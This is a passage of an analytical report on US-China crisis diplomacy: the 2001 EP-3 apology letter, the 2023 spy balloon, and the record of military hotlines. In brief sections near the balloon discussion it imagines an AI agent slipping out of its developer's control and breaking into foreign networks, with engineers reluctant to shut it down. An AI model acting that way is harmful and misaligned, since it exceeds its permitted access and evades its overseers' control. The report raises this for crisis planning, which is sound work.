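The agreement nearly collapsed on 11 April. The Foreign Ministry asked for a signed copy of the letter before Tang met Prueher, would not say when the crew could leave, and produced a transfer document that blamed the United States for the collision. Prueher rejected all of this. His staff warned that he would not meet Tang without assurances about the crew's release, and that he would leave without handing over the letter if Chinese journalists were in the room. The ministry conceded. Tang accepted the letter that afternoon, and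 the crew flew out the next morning.

### What "very sorry" meant

The letter expressed "sincere regret" over the missing Chinese pilot and aircraft. It said "very sorry" twice, once to the Chinese people and Wang's family for their loss, and once because the American plane had entered China's airspace and landed without verbal clearance. It noted that the crew had made an emergency landing for their own safety. It also set a meeting for 18 April to discuss the cause of the accident, ways to avoid another and the return of the plane, and acknowledged that China intended to raise US reconnaissance flights at the meeting.

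The letter did not say who had caused the collision, admit that the flight was illegal, promise to end such flights or offer compensation. The second "very sorry" covered only the missing clearance, not the landing itself. Americans who worked on the letter have since given different accounts of this part. Prueher and Johnson recall being sorry that the Chinese had not heard the distress call, while Wilder recalls regret that China had no chance to approve the landing.

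China had demanded a *daoqian*, a formal apology. In English, "sorry" can admit fault or only express sympathy, so a translator into Chinese has to choose between the two. *The EP-3 Standoff and Diplomatic Resolution (2001)* (2019), a chapter in a history of China's navy, reports that Chinese officials used both *feichang baoqian* ("very sorry") and *wanxi*, a word for regret, while the American embassy's own Chinese translation used only *wanxi*. Tang's memoir gives the phrase as *shenke qianyi*, deep regret or deep apology. *Baoqian* and *qianyi* share a character with *daoqian*, so a Chinese reader could easily read the letter as an apology even though it avoided the usual word for one.

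Tang asked experienced translators to polish the Chinese text, and they assured him that "sorry" counted as an apology between governments. Leigh-Wai Doo, a former Honolulu councilman who flew to Hainan on his own initiative, claims some of the credit. He told The Wire China that he showed officials there an Oxford dictionary that listed "apologise" as a synonym for "sorry". No other participant has confirmed that this made any difference.

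The two governments were speaking to different publics in different languages, so neither had to accept the other's interpretation. Bush could say truthfully that he had not apologised, and only an ambassador had signed the letter. Tang could tell Chinese readers that Washington had apologised, and he stressed a covering letter from Powell saying that Prueher acted on Bush's authority. Jiang had hinted in Chile that he would settle for something like this, remarking that people who bump into each other in the street normally say "excuse me". Wilder's analysts told Bush that this meant Jiang no longer needed a formal apology.

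Mulvenon's September 2001 essay, *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis*, reports that some PLA officers did not accept the official interpretation. They saw the outcome as civilian weakness because the United States had met none of Jiang's four conditions (an apology, an explanation, compensation and an end to the flights) before the crew went home. The day after the crew left, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld showed reporters a video of an earlier dangerous intercept, which made the ambiguity harder to maintain.

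### Did the PLA mislead the leaders?

In the Chinese version, the fighters were flying parallel to the EP-3, 400 metres away, when it suddenly turned and rammed Wang's plane. Prueher, a former naval pilot, told Chinese officials that this was impossible. If two planes fly side by side at the same speed and one turns towards the other, the second will have moved ahead by the time the first crosses the gap, so the EP-3 would have passed behind the fighter. Few claims about what an AI system did would be this easy for an ambassador to check.

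China's leaders, then, almost certainly received a false account. Mulvenon thinks the PLA high command probably misrepresented the collision to them. Details such as the distance between the planes, or the claim that the EP-3's radio still worked, could only have come from the military. The report probably went from Lingshui through the regional headquarters and the General Staff to the Central Military Commission, though it may have skipped some levels. Officers at each level had a chance to make the military look better, and civilians probably first saw the report at the top. Mulvenon found no mention in the official press of any civilian travelling to the base to check it. Jiang also had a reason not to press the generals, because he probably needed their support to remain the commission's chairman after the 2002 Party congress.

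James Moriarty, the embassy's political counsellor, told The Wire China that when Prueher explained the geometry of the collision at the Foreign Ministry, the diplomats in the front rows looked shocked, while the men in leather jackets behind them, whom he took for PLA officers, stared straight ahead. He was convinced that the diplomats had just realised the military had deceived them. His account is weak evidence, because he was guessing both who the men were and what the diplomats were thinking.

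There are also reasons to doubt that the high command knowingly lied. The false account probably began with Wang's wingman, Zhao Yu. The EP-3 turned hard to the left just after the impact, and the US Navy's report suggests that Zhao may have mistaken this turn for the cause of the collision. That could explain why the account was wrong about which plane hit the other, but it doesn't explain the figure of 400 metres.

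Blair's recollection also complicates Mulvenon's argument. At a seminar in Beijing some years later, he learned that five different reports had gone up from Hainan, including one each from the navy, the army commander, the senior Party official and the governor. If so, the PLA did not control all the information, and the leaders knew that the accounts conflicted. The governor had not seen the collision, though, so his report may have differed only on what happened after the landing. Washington had also warned the Foreign Ministry in December about the dangerous flying, so the civilians had heard about the problem from outside the PLA.

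Kan and colleagues found little sign that the generals were directing policy. Jiang and the diplomats spoke first, and the defence ministry's first statement, on 4 April, did not demand an apology. Mulvenon noticed that military newspapers repeated Jiang's conditions but left out the friendlier remarks about the United States that civilian papers printed. He could not tell whether this was a real split or a division of labour. Even if the officers followed the leaders on policy, they could still have misled them about the facts.

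Chinese records could settle most of this. The base's radar track might show how far apart the planes were, and Zhao's radio traffic and debriefing would show what he said before anyone could edit it. Comparing these with the reports that reached the Central Military Commission would show where the account became false. Notes of the leaders' first discussion would show whether anyone questioned it. In April 2001 Beijing said it had clear evidence of American fault, but it does not seem to have released any of these records.

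The simplest explanation is that Zhao gave a false account, his superiors did not want to check it, and the leaders adopted it before comparing the reports. This explanation does not require a plot by the high command. Beijing blamed the United States within about twelve hours, but by Blair's account officials took much longer to work out what had happened. Correcting the story after that would have meant telling the public that Wang, a national hero, had caused his own death.

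### Reaching Jiang by another route

Prueher came to suspect that the Foreign Ministry was not passing on his arguments accurately. He had prepared for this, partly by luck. At a dinner in Hawaii, he had met a man he describes as something like Jiang's chief of staff, and he called on him when he first arrived as ambassador. The man told him that the ministry would not always present his views to Jiang as he would like, and named two people close to Jiang who could help: Liu Mingkang, the head of the Bank of China, and Dai Bingguo, a Party official. Prueher had tea with each of them long before he needed their help.

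Prueher told The Wire China that he used these contacts during the crisis when he thought his message was not getting through. He does not say what he told the two men or whether he got an answer, so it is hard to know how much they helped. They could help an American argument bypass the ministry, but they probably could not speed up the leaders' decision. The arrangement also depended on Prueher's personal relationship with Jiang, which began when Prueher commanded US forces in the Pacific. Moriarty doubts that an ambassador would have such contacts under Xi, and Prueher says he does not know whether Xi has a relationship with anyone.

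### What helped and what hurt

Blair thinks Chinese officials did not return calls because they did not know what to do. He says that Chinese participants at the later seminar confirmed this and proudly presented a new system for managing crises. Chinese accounts put more weight on American conduct. Wu Xinbo argues that mismanagement by both governments, rather than the collision itself, created the diplomatic crisis. He criticises Washington for sending three destroyers and for Bush's strongly worded public statement, and Beijing for delaying the crew's release. Tang blames the reconnaissance flights, which he thinks made an accident almost inevitable.

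Confusion explains the first three days fairly well, but not the following week, when the Foreign Ministry knew what it wanted and was sending back drafts. Godwin thinks Beijing prolonged the talks on purpose, as he believes it did in 1999, and could do so because it held the crew. Both sides agree that nobody planned the collision. The White House wondered at first whether China was testing a new president, but Blair and the CIA both advised that it was not.

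The destroyers probably did more harm than good. Tang says their presence off Hainan angered Chinese officials and the public, and the People's Daily welcomed the decision to withdraw them. Later, at what the navy history calls a crucial stage, Blair offered to send an aircraft carrier. Prueher declined because he feared that such a strong signal would backfire and prolong the standoff. The reaction to the three destroyers suggests that he was right, though nobody can know what effect a carrier would have had.

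Prueher thinks the most useful step was to stop arguing about blame. He and Zhou had argued about it for two days when Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar who had served in Clinton's White House, visited the embassy and told Prueher that the Chinese would never admit fault. Powell agreed to drop the subject and call the event a collision. Wilder's analysts advised the White House to say as little as possible while China mourned its pilot, a period they guessed would last about a week.

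An anonymous official later said that China gave way only after Powell and Bush warned, on 8 and 9 April, that the whole relationship was at risk, but the timing makes this doubtful. By Tang's account, the draft of 8 April met most of China's demands before Bush spoke. China then toughened its tactics, making last-minute demands on 11 April.

The participants disagree about whether the same approach would work today. Blair expects it to, because he cannot see how either side would gain from escalation. Wilder expects a much worse crisis, because there is less trust and China's top leaders still will not take calls.

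### The aircraft and the bill

The United States did not get the plane back until July. The Defense Department took over the American side of the talks, while the Foreign Ministry kept control of the Chinese side. At the first meeting, on 18 April, the Chinese team repeated its version of the collision until the American delegation's leader threatened to walk out.

Prueher says that Chinese officials had privately told him the United States could fly the plane home at the end of May, and he blames the Pentagon's hardball tactics for losing the offer. Tang instead points to the reconnaissance flights near China, which the United States resumed without warning on 7 May. He says Beijing would not then let a repaired EP-3 take off from Hainan as if nothing had happened. The two explanations are compatible, and in both, China refused because of something Washington did after the crew was safe.

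American technicians took the EP-3 apart, and a chartered Russian cargo plane carried away the last pieces on 3 July. Kan and colleagues put the cost of the recovery contract at up to $5.8 million. China billed the United States about $1 million, including the cost of detaining the crew. The Pentagon made a non-negotiable offer of $34,567, which China rejected.

Chinese pilots flew more carefully after the flights resumed. Blair says this was partly because American fighters now stayed close to the surveillance planes, and partly because China's leaders had learned that a reckless junior pilot could cause them serious trouble. Washington had broken off military relations this time, and they recovered slowly. The two countries' regular defence talks did not resume until December 2002.

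## The 2023 surveillance balloon

At the start of 2023, Beijing and Washington were again trying to repair relations. China had cut off military talks and several other dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Presidents Biden and Xi met in Bali that November and agreed to resume some of these talks, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to leave for Beijing on 3 February. Beijing could present itself as the victim in 1999 and 2001, but this time a Chinese balloon, launched from China, was flying over the United States.

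### Eight days from Alaska to the Atlantic

The balloon took off from Hainan in late January, and American agencies tracked it from the start, according to the journalist Nicas, whose report gives the fullest account of the private exchanges. It entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January, crossed part of Canada and drifted south to Montana, where the United States keeps nuclear missiles. Officials briefed Biden on 31 January, but no published record shows anyone raising the balloon with Beijing before 1 February.

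At about 6.30 p.m. on 1 February, Blinken and his deputy, Wendy Sherman, formally protested to Zhu Haiquan, a senior Chinese diplomat in Washington, and told him that his government had to do something. Zhu seemed surprised. Two Trump administration officials later described State Department records of that day's talks to Fox News. According to them, Blinken warned that publicity could have "profound implications" for the relationship, and another American official said that the longer the balloon stayed, the more likely the news was to get out. A former Biden official added that Washington had warned it might destroy the balloon. The Trump officials had a political reason to show their predecessors worrying about publicity. But if the accounts are right, Beijing knew from the first evening that both exposure and a shootdown were possible.

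The news got out on 2 February, after a man in Billings photographed the balloon from his driveway. The Pentagon announced that it was tracking a suspected Chinese surveillance balloon and had decided not to shoot it down because debris might hurt people on the ground (Copp and Baldor, 2023). At a press conference in Beijing on 3 February, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that China was "gathering and verifying the facts". Around the same time, ministry officials privately told the American embassy that the balloon was a harmless civilian craft that had gone off course.

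The ministry posted its public explanation, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Unintended Entry* (2023), at 9.32 p.m. Beijing time (8.32 a.m. in Washington), 38 hours after the protest to Zhu. The ministry said that wind had blown a civilian research airship far off its planned course, and that China regretted the airship's unintended entry into American airspace.

Blinken postponed his trip the same day, hours before he was due to leave. He told Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, by telephone that sending the balloon was irresponsible, according to PBS. The balloon then appeared to speed up, but Chinese officials waited until 4 February, when it was nearing the coast, to tell the Americans that its controllers were trying to hurry it out of American airspace. The message baffled Biden's officials, who by then wanted to examine the balloon's sensors. That afternoon an American F-22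 fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina.

The ministry's protest against the shootdown was online by 8 p.m. Washington time that day. In 1999 and 2001 Beijing had also taken about half a day to protest. It therefore took roughly three times as long to explain its own balloon flight as it usually takes to protest American actions. Washington also caused some of the delay by waiting four days after the balloon reached Alaska to tell Beijing, although the balloon's operators presumably already knew its location.

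### From regret to accusation

Susan Thornton, a former acting assistant secretary of state, could not recall another statement of regret from the Chinese government's podium in her whole career. She said this in a discussion published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Two weeks after the statement, Wang Yi called the American response "absurd and hysterical", as Axios' *Blinken meets top China diplomat for 1st time* (2023) reported. Beijing's tone changed in stages:

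| Beijing time | What Beijing said | What Washington had just done |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February, 9.32 p.m. | China regrets the airship's unintended entry | Announced that it was tracking the balloon |
| 4 February, 10.21 a.m. | Some American politicians and media are using the incident to smear China | Postponed Blinken's visit |
| 5 February, 8.58 a.m. | The use of force was a "clear overreaction" | Shot the balloon down |
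| 9 February | Talk of a balloon "fleet" is probably information warfare | Said that Chinese balloons had flown over five continents |
| 13 February | American balloons have entered Chinese airspace more than ten times since the start of 2022 | Blacklisted six Chinese companies |

The change began while the balloon was still in the air, when the ministry posted its first accusation in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on US Annoucement of the Postponement* (2023). Those remarks were fairly mild, because they blamed unnamed politicians and journalists and said that China respected Blinken's decision. The ministry accused the American government itself only after the shootdown, in *The Foreign Ministry Issues Statement on the US Claim* (2023).

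The postponement of Blinken's trip seems to explain Beijing's shift from regret to accusation better than American publicity does. Beijing expressed regret about half a day after the Pentagon's announcement, so publicity at first made China more conciliatory. The postponement was the main event between that regret and the first accusation. Beijing had made an unusual concession and got nothing in return, which probably strengthened anyone in Beijing who had opposed making it. No Chinese account of the internal discussion is available to confirm this.

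Thornton thinks Blinken should have gone to Beijing and used China's embarrassment to negotiate rules for high-altitude balloons. Shooting the balloon down let China campaign against American militarism instead. *The China Balloon Incident*, an article critical of Washington, also criticizes the postponement of Blinken's trip and notes that Wang had urged calm. Tyler Jost, a political scientist in the same discussion as Thornton, disagreed. He argued that American officials found it hard to treat China's expression of regret as sincere because it came with a "boldfaced lie" about what the balloon was for.

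Poor coordination within the Chinese government mainly explains the delay. When a reporter asked on 6 February whether the Foreign Ministry had learned of the balloon before or after the Americans found it, the spokeswoman replied that China had checked the facts after the American side informed it (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 6, 2023*, 2023). That strongly suggests the diplomats had not known about the balloon before then. They also seem to have underestimated how much it mattered. Etienne Soula, an analyst quoted by Stars and Stripes (2023), noted that the ministry was still giving curt, dismissive answers the previous Friday, when the story was already growing fast.

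Coordination between the balloon's operators and the Foreign Ministry may have affected the tone of China's response. If the operators told the ministry it was a weather balloon, the diplomats may have believed this and repeated it in public. Once the Americans had the wreckage, Beijing had to either withdraw the story or attack the people disproving it. But nobody outside the Chinese government knows what the operators said, and the diplomats may have known from the start that the story was false.

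### The call to Wei Fenghe

Within hours of the shootdown, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over a secure line. Wei declined. The Pentagon disclosed the refusal on 7 February. Two days later, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, Senior Colonel Tan Kefei, said Wei had declined because the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for the two militaries to talk, in the translation used by Radio Free Asia's *China’s defense minister snubs US counterpart over balloon shooting* (2023). Tan said Washington had attacked a civilian airship and set a very bad precedent.

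Tan presented the refusal as a response to American behaviour and did not say that Wei was unavailable or waiting for instructions. But he gave this reason five days after the request, after the Pentagon had made the refusal public, so it may not have been the original reason. Regular defence talks had been suspended since Pelosi's visit, but Austin and Wei had spoken in November, so the suspension did not rule out a call between ministers.

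Beijing was still talking to Washington through its diplomats. Vice Foreign Minister Xie Feng complained to the American embassy on 5 February. On 7 February the Chinese embassy's acting head complained to officials from the State Department and the National Security Council, according to Air and Space Forces Magazine. Each time, China delivered a protest it had already agreed on. By contrast, Austin would have led the call with Wei, who might have had to answer questions about whose balloon it was.

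The refusal probably did little damage, because the United States had already shot down the balloon. Wei also wouldn't have had the authority to settle much. The refusal would have mattered more if Austin had been calling to ask China to stop something.

### What Xi knew

CNN (2023) reported that American officials told members of Congress on 9 February that the order to send the balloon was given without Xi's knowledge. The officials also believed that the PLA's senior leaders had not known of the mission over the United States, and that China was still trying to work out how it had happened. But a person briefed on the matter described Xi's ignorance to CNN only as "the working theory and an ongoing intelligence gap".

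A week later Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that Xi probably knew about the balloon programme but not about this flight until it became news. *Balloon Crisis Highlighted a Split in China’s Leadership, Pentagon Official Says* (Schmitt and Montague, 2023) quotes him as suspecting that Xi asked the military about the balloon and that officers "started to backpedal and to make excuses". Kahl worded this as a guess. He also suggested that senior Chinese officers had taken advantage of the balloon's drift once it was over Montana. That is hard to reconcile with what Congress heard about the PLA's leaders, unless they learned of the flight only while it was under way.

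CIA director William Burns was more cautious. He said he couldn't say what China's leaders had known about the balloon's path, or when, according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA director ‘can’t say’ if Chinese leadership knew of spy balloon*. Then in June Biden told donors in California that Xi had been upset because he "didn't know it was there". An official who had seen the intelligence told the New York Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times (2023), that Biden's account matched the US government's private assessment.

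These statements probably rest on much the same intelligence, so they are not independent confirmations. The administration also had a motive for making them. Alfred Wu, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNN that Washington might be trying to save face for Xi so it could keep talking to him. Wu doubted that someone who wants total control would leave such a flight to subordinates. But saving face doesn't explain Biden's remark in June, which embarrassed Xi the day after Xi received Blinken. The remark also surprised Biden's own officials, so Biden, at least, seems to have believed what he said.

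Xi could have been unaware of the balloon without anyone defying him. The Atlantic Council argues that his control over the PLA rules out sabotage of Blinken's visit, and that the balloon's course may have been set before the PLA knew the visit's dates. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested to CNN that launches had become routine because other countries rarely complained, so no senior official was weighing the political risk. American silence about earlier balloons would have encouraged this. According to the Pentagon, at least three crossed the continental United States during Trump's first term.

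Xi most likely knew China had surveillance balloons but did not know about this one until it was in trouble. That would also fit the high threshold for involving Xi that the Quincy Institute's Chinese contact described. Nothing published shows when he found out.

### What the balloon was and what it collected

Beijing said that the airship was civilian and that the wind had blown it off course. The second claim has held up fairly well. By mid-February American officials increasingly believed that the balloon had been heading for Guam and Hawaii to watch military bases there. General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, later said that its motor could not overcome the winds at 60,000 feet. Washington also had to change its account, since a senior American defence official had said on the day of the shootdown that the balloon "purposely traversed" the United States and Canada.

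The claim that the balloon was a civilian weather balloon has much less support. American U-2 spy planes photographed it in flight, and a State Department official quoted by Handley (2023) said the images showed antennas probably able to collect and locate communications, and solar panels large enough to power several sensors. The official said this equipment did not match a weather balloon's, and American officials also said the manufacturer had direct ties to the PLA. In the same week, China admitted that a second balloon, over Latin America, was also Chinese, and described it as a civilian airship that had also strayed off course, during a test flight.

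Nearly all of this evidence comes from the American government, but China could easily have answered some of it by naming the airship's owner. The ministry promised to protect the rights of "the company concerned" but did not identify the company when reporters asked on 9 and 13 February, or in April. Nicas reports that the operators may have worked for a civilian balloon maker under contract to the PLA. If so, the airship could have belonged to a company and still have been part of a military project.

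American accounts of what the balloon collected also changed:

- **February:** officials said it could intercept electronic communications and was sending encrypted signals to Chinese satellites. They insisted that it had gathered nothing China could not already get by other means.
- **April:** news reports said that it had gathered intelligence on American military sites, as the Sherbrooke Record recounts.
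- **June:** the Pentagon said that it had not collected intelligence while crossing the United States, and that American countermeasures had helped, according to DW's *Chinese spy balloon did not collect information, US says*.
- **September:** Milley said that the intelligence agencies had high confidence it had collected nothing, and that it had sent no intelligence back to China.

CBS News' *The bizarre secret behind China's spy balloon* reported that examination of the wreckage showed the sensors had never been switched on over the continental United States. The encrypted signals may therefore have carried only position or control data, though no official has said so. If the sensors stayed off throughout, there was little intelligence collection for American countermeasures to prevent. Kahl's suggestion that Chinese officers used the drift to spy on Montana also looks less likely. Somebody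 in China may have realised the balloon was in the wrong place and kept the sensors off to limit the trouble.

### An accident that began in China

Of the three crises, the balloon most resembles an accident at a Chinese AI developer, because China's own system caused it and Beijing could get most of the facts without asking Washington. Someone in China knew who had launched the balloon, what it carried and where it was meant to go. In 1999 the United States held the important records, and in 2001 each side had its own witnesses. A lack of information from the Americans is therefore unlikely to explain Beijing's slowness in 2023. Either the facts took more than a day to reach the Foreign Ministry, or officials needed that long to decide what to say.

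The same thing could happen if a Chinese company lost control of an AI agent and it began breaking into American networks. American security firms might notice before the Chinese government did, and the first Chinese diplomat to hear about it might be as surprised as Zhu. The engineers who understood the system might also be working under a military contract they were not allowed to discuss.

Even a built-in way to stop an AI system might not help. The balloon had a self-destruct mechanism, but it did not go off when the balloon neared Alaska on 28 January. American officials did not know whether the operators had tried to trigger it and failed, had expected the wind to carry the balloon out over the Arctic, or had chosen not to destroy it. Engineers with a misbehaving AI system would be similarly tempted to wait and hope, because shutting it down could be costly and would draw attention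 to the mistake.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. The balloon was a spying device, so Beijing had a secret to protect. It might have less reason to lie about an accident with a commercial AI product. The balloon was also slow, visible from the ground and harmless to the people below, so Washington could safely wait until it was over water to shoot it down. Jost advised planning for crises in which lower-level Chinese officials do not respond for a couple of days. Waiting that long was feasible with a balloon but would be much harder with software that was still spreading.

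### Nine months to a summit

Blinken and Wang met on 18 February at the Munich Security Conference. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson on the China-US Engagement* (2023), Beijing called the meeting an "informal contact" and stressed that the Americans had asked for it. Wang protested against the use of force. Blinken said such a flight must never happen again, according to DW's *Top US, Chinese diplomats hold talks amid 'spy balloon' spat* (2023). Two days earlier, Biden had said he planned to speak to Xi, but they did not meet until November.

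That spring the dispute turned to what Washington would publish about the balloon. A Chinese official told Reuters that a new visit by Blinken was more likely if the United States shelved the issue, and that China did not want the FBI to release details of its investigation. Reuters' *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon* also reports that Sherman was eager to reschedule the trip. Beijing had demanded in 1999 that Washington publish the full results of its inquiry into the embassy bombing, but it opposed publication in 2023, when the findings would embarrass China.

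Blinken reached Beijing in June, more than four months after the postponement, and met Xi on the 19th. China still refused to resume military talks (Fortune, 2023). The next day Biden made his remark about what Xi had known and called him a dictator. Beijing objected strongly but let the recovery in relations continue.

Lillis and Bertrand report in *China appears to have suspended spy balloon program after February shootdown* that American officials believed China's leaders had deliberately stopped launching surveillance balloons after February. As with the more careful flying after 2001, Beijing seems to have corrected the practice without admitting it had been wrong. Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, just over nine months after the shootdown, and agreed to restore high-level military contacts.

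## The record of hotlines between the two countries

When Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contact, they were mostly reviving earlier arrangements. A hotline is a standing voice, video or text link for urgent contact between two governments or militaries. China and the United States have agreed on several since 1998. They have also set up regular military meetings, which officials often mention together with the hotlines, but scheduled meetings are little help in a sudden emergency such as a collision.

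A phone line does not guarantee that China will answer. In December 1997, when Prueher commanded US forces in the Pacific, a Chinese naval officer asked him what he had been thinking during the Taiwan Strait crisis. "I remember wishing I had your telephone number," Prueher replied. He had the numbers by the time of the EP-3 collision, but neither the Foreign Ministry nor the PLA would answer or return his calls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*.

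### The lines in order of creation

Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, trace most of these arrangements:

| Date | Arrangement | Who talks | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) | Officers, mainly from the Chinese navy and the US Pacific command | Scheduled meetings on safety at sea and in the air |
| April 1998 | Presidential line | The two presidents | Secure telephone, after staff arrange the call |
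| February 2008 | Defense Telephone Link | Defence ministers and senior officers | Secure voice, with video added in 2015, at an agreed time |
| 2016 | Cybercrime hotline | Officials who deal with cybercrime | Hotline for cybercrime and related issues |
| August 2017 | Joint staff dialogue | Three-star officers on the two joint staffs | Direct contact between the staffs |
| 2020 | Crisis Communications Working Group | Defence officials and officers | Meetings on how to communicate in a crisis |
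| September 2024 | Theatre commanders' contact | The heads of US Indo-Pacific Command and the PLA's Southern Theatre Command | Video call |

The Defense Telephone Link between the two defence ministries took four years to negotiate. The Pentagon formally proposed it in February 2004, and the PLA gave no encouraging sign until June 2007. In March 2009, a year after the agreement, Chinese ships harassed American surveillance ships, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates said he had not used the line. The Congressional Research Service reports that the PLA did not agree to use it until May 2011. The Obama administration later began using it for routine conversations as well as crises, and top officers and defence ministers spoke several times in 2013.

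General Joseph Dunford, then the top American officer, signed the 2017 agreement in Beijing with his Chinese counterpart. Garamone (2017) reports that American staff officers meant it to mitigate crises. The theatre commanders' contact is less formal. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, written shortly after the 2024 call, still describes a hotline at that level as an aspiration. The lack of one matters because a theatre commander, unlike China's defence minister, can give orders to ships and aircraft.

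### The MMCA since 1998

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) is the oldest of these arrangements and the least like a hotline. The Congressional Research Service describes it as an agreement "to talk about talking". It did not specify how the two sides should communicate in a crisis. Randy Schriver, a former American official, said the United States would have called it an incidents-at-sea agreement, like its 1972 accord with Moscow, but wanted to avoid the Cold War connotations.

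Progress under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) was slow. The US and Chinese navies held their first joint search-and-rescue exercise under it in autumn 2006, after eight years of talks. The two sides held no MMCA meetings in 2007, and around the time the annual meeting resumed in February 2008, the PLA was seeking to amend the agreement. China has sent mainly naval officers to the meetings, although its air force flies some of the fighters that intercept American planes.

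At a meeting in Honolulu in October 2010, American officers raised several dangerous encounters. The Chinese officers rejected the possibility of an accident. They said that any risk came from American operations and that another collision would therefore be the United States' fault.

Two memoranda signed in 2014 gave the talks more to discuss. One covers notice of major military activities, and the other sets rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, based largely on existing international rules. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) reports that officers meeting in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026 reviewed how the two sides had applied those rules over the past year and agreed on an agenda for 2027. China Daily reported that, after an earlier meeting in 2026, the Chinese navy said both sides believed communication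 would help their personnel act more professionally. The navy also repeated its objection to actions that endanger China's sovereignty. Regular talks like these may prevent some accidents, but they don't give either side a contact to call after an accident.

### How the two sides arrange a call

An annex of September 2015 sets out the procedure for the Defense Telephone Link. In the text published by the USC US-China Institute, it works like this:

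1. The side that wants to talk sends a written proposal. It names the caller and the person wanted, gives the reason, and offers a time and an alternative.
2. It normally gives 48 hours' notice, but in a crisis it can ask for a call without any.
3. The other side answers yes or no in writing within 24 hours.
4. If the person wanted is unavailable, or the two sides cannot agree on a time, either can propose someone else, including someone more junior.
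5. The two sides try to complete the call within 48 hours of the proposal.

The whole procedure is voluntary. China Brief describes the 48 hours as a required response window, which is stricter than the annex. Beijing could take a full day to reply and another day to hold the call and still comply with the agreement. It can also decline, so Wei Fenghe broke no rule by refusing Austin's call in February 2023, provided that China sent its answer in writing within a day.

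After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct link for written messages. Operators were always on duty, so a warning would arrive even if the leader at the other end did not want a conversation. The two governments used the link dozens of times. According to The National Interest's *Hotline Diplomacy is No Cold War Relic*, they exchanged messages frequently during the 1967 Middle East war, and the Americans used it to explain what their Mediterranean fleet was doing. On the Defense Telephone Link, by contrast, the caller can include a sentence or two in the written request when giving the reason for the call, but must wait for the other side's consent before saying the rest.

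Staffing a hotline around the clock guarantees that messages are delivered, but not that they get a useful reply. In 2016 a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone. Its crew acknowledged the American radio messages asking for the drone back, then ignored them, perhaps because they had no authority to return it. Delivery alone might still help a lot in an AI incident, because an American official could tell Beijing within minutes that a program attacking Chinese networks was out of control, even if no Chinese official was ready to respond.

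### Known attempts at urgent contact

The table lists the attempts from 1999 to late 2026 with reasonably clear published accounts. Some response times are measured from the incident and others from the request.

| Date | Trigger | Who asked | Answered? | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | Embassy bombing | Clinton, for Jiang | Not at first | About 5 days from the first attempt |
| April 2001 | EP-3 collision | Prueher, for the Foreign Ministry and the PLA | No, but a meeting followed | About 12 hours from the collision |
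| May 2008 | Sichuan earthquake | US Pacific commander, for a PLA deputy chief of staff | Yes | Unknown |
| 2016 | Seizure of an underwater drone | US Navy, by radio | Acknowledged, then ignored | No substantive reply by radio |
| October 2020 | Chinese fear of an American attack | Milley, for Li | Yes | Unknown |
| December 2020 | Continuing Chinese concern | The Chinese side, for Milley | Yes | 8 days |
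| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | Austin and Milley, for their counterparts | No | Austin spoke to Wei in November |
| 1 February 2023 | Balloon over Montana | Blinken and Sherman, through a Chinese diplomat | Yes, in a public statement | 38 hours |
| 4 February 2023 | Balloon shot down | Austin, for Wei | Refused | No call took place |

No top Chinese leader or defence minister in these cases took an American call within a day while the two governments were in open dispute. No urgent request since February 2023 seems to have become public, so the table does not show how the restored contacts would work in a crisis.

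Some accounts of these episodes are careless. The National Interest article states that the Bush administration made twelve calls in 2001 and that China snubbed every one, whereas other accounts describe a wait of twelve hours. The twelve calls may be a misreading of the twelve hours. The same article describes phones ringing in empty rooms in February 2023, but the Pentagon and the Chinese defence ministry both said that Wei declined the call. The difference matters because an empty room would suggest that China needed more duty officers, and more staff would not have changed Wei's decision.

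### The calls that went through

The Defense Telephone Link was first used operationally in May 2008, after the Sichuan earthquake, when Admiral Timothy Keating, the US Pacific commander, spoke to General Ma Xiaotian about two American transport planes carrying relief supplies. The call showed that the equipment worked and that the PLA could take a call about help for China, but it did not test the link in a confrontation.

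The best evidence that the line can work in a dangerous period comes from late 2020. General Milley called General Li Zuocheng, the chief of the PLA's joint staff, to assure him that President Trump was not about to start a military crisis with China before the November election. Freeman and McFarland give some of the credit to unofficial contacts, who had told American defence officials about China's worries. Milley therefore already knew about China's fear when he called, and he used the call to answer it.

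In September 2021, Milley told the Senate Armed Services Committee that intelligence about Chinese fears of an attack had led to two calls with Li, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021. The Chinese side had asked for the second call on 31 December. Before it took place, rioters stormed the US Capitol, which gave Li a new reason to wonder who was in control in Washington. The call took eight days to arrange even though both officers were willing to talk, so some of the delay in this system comes from scheduling, whichever side asks.

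These two calls are good evidence that senior Chinese officers will listen to reassurance about war, at least when they think an attack may be coming. They are weaker evidence about a crisis that begins with actual harm. In October 2020 nobody had died, Beijing had not publicly accused Washington of anything in particular, and Li mainly had to listen, without explaining or conceding anything.

### The break in 2022 and the restoration

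Austin and Milley both failed to reach their Chinese counterparts during the crisis over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. On 5 August 2022, three days after she landed, China's Foreign Ministry cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks and the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings.

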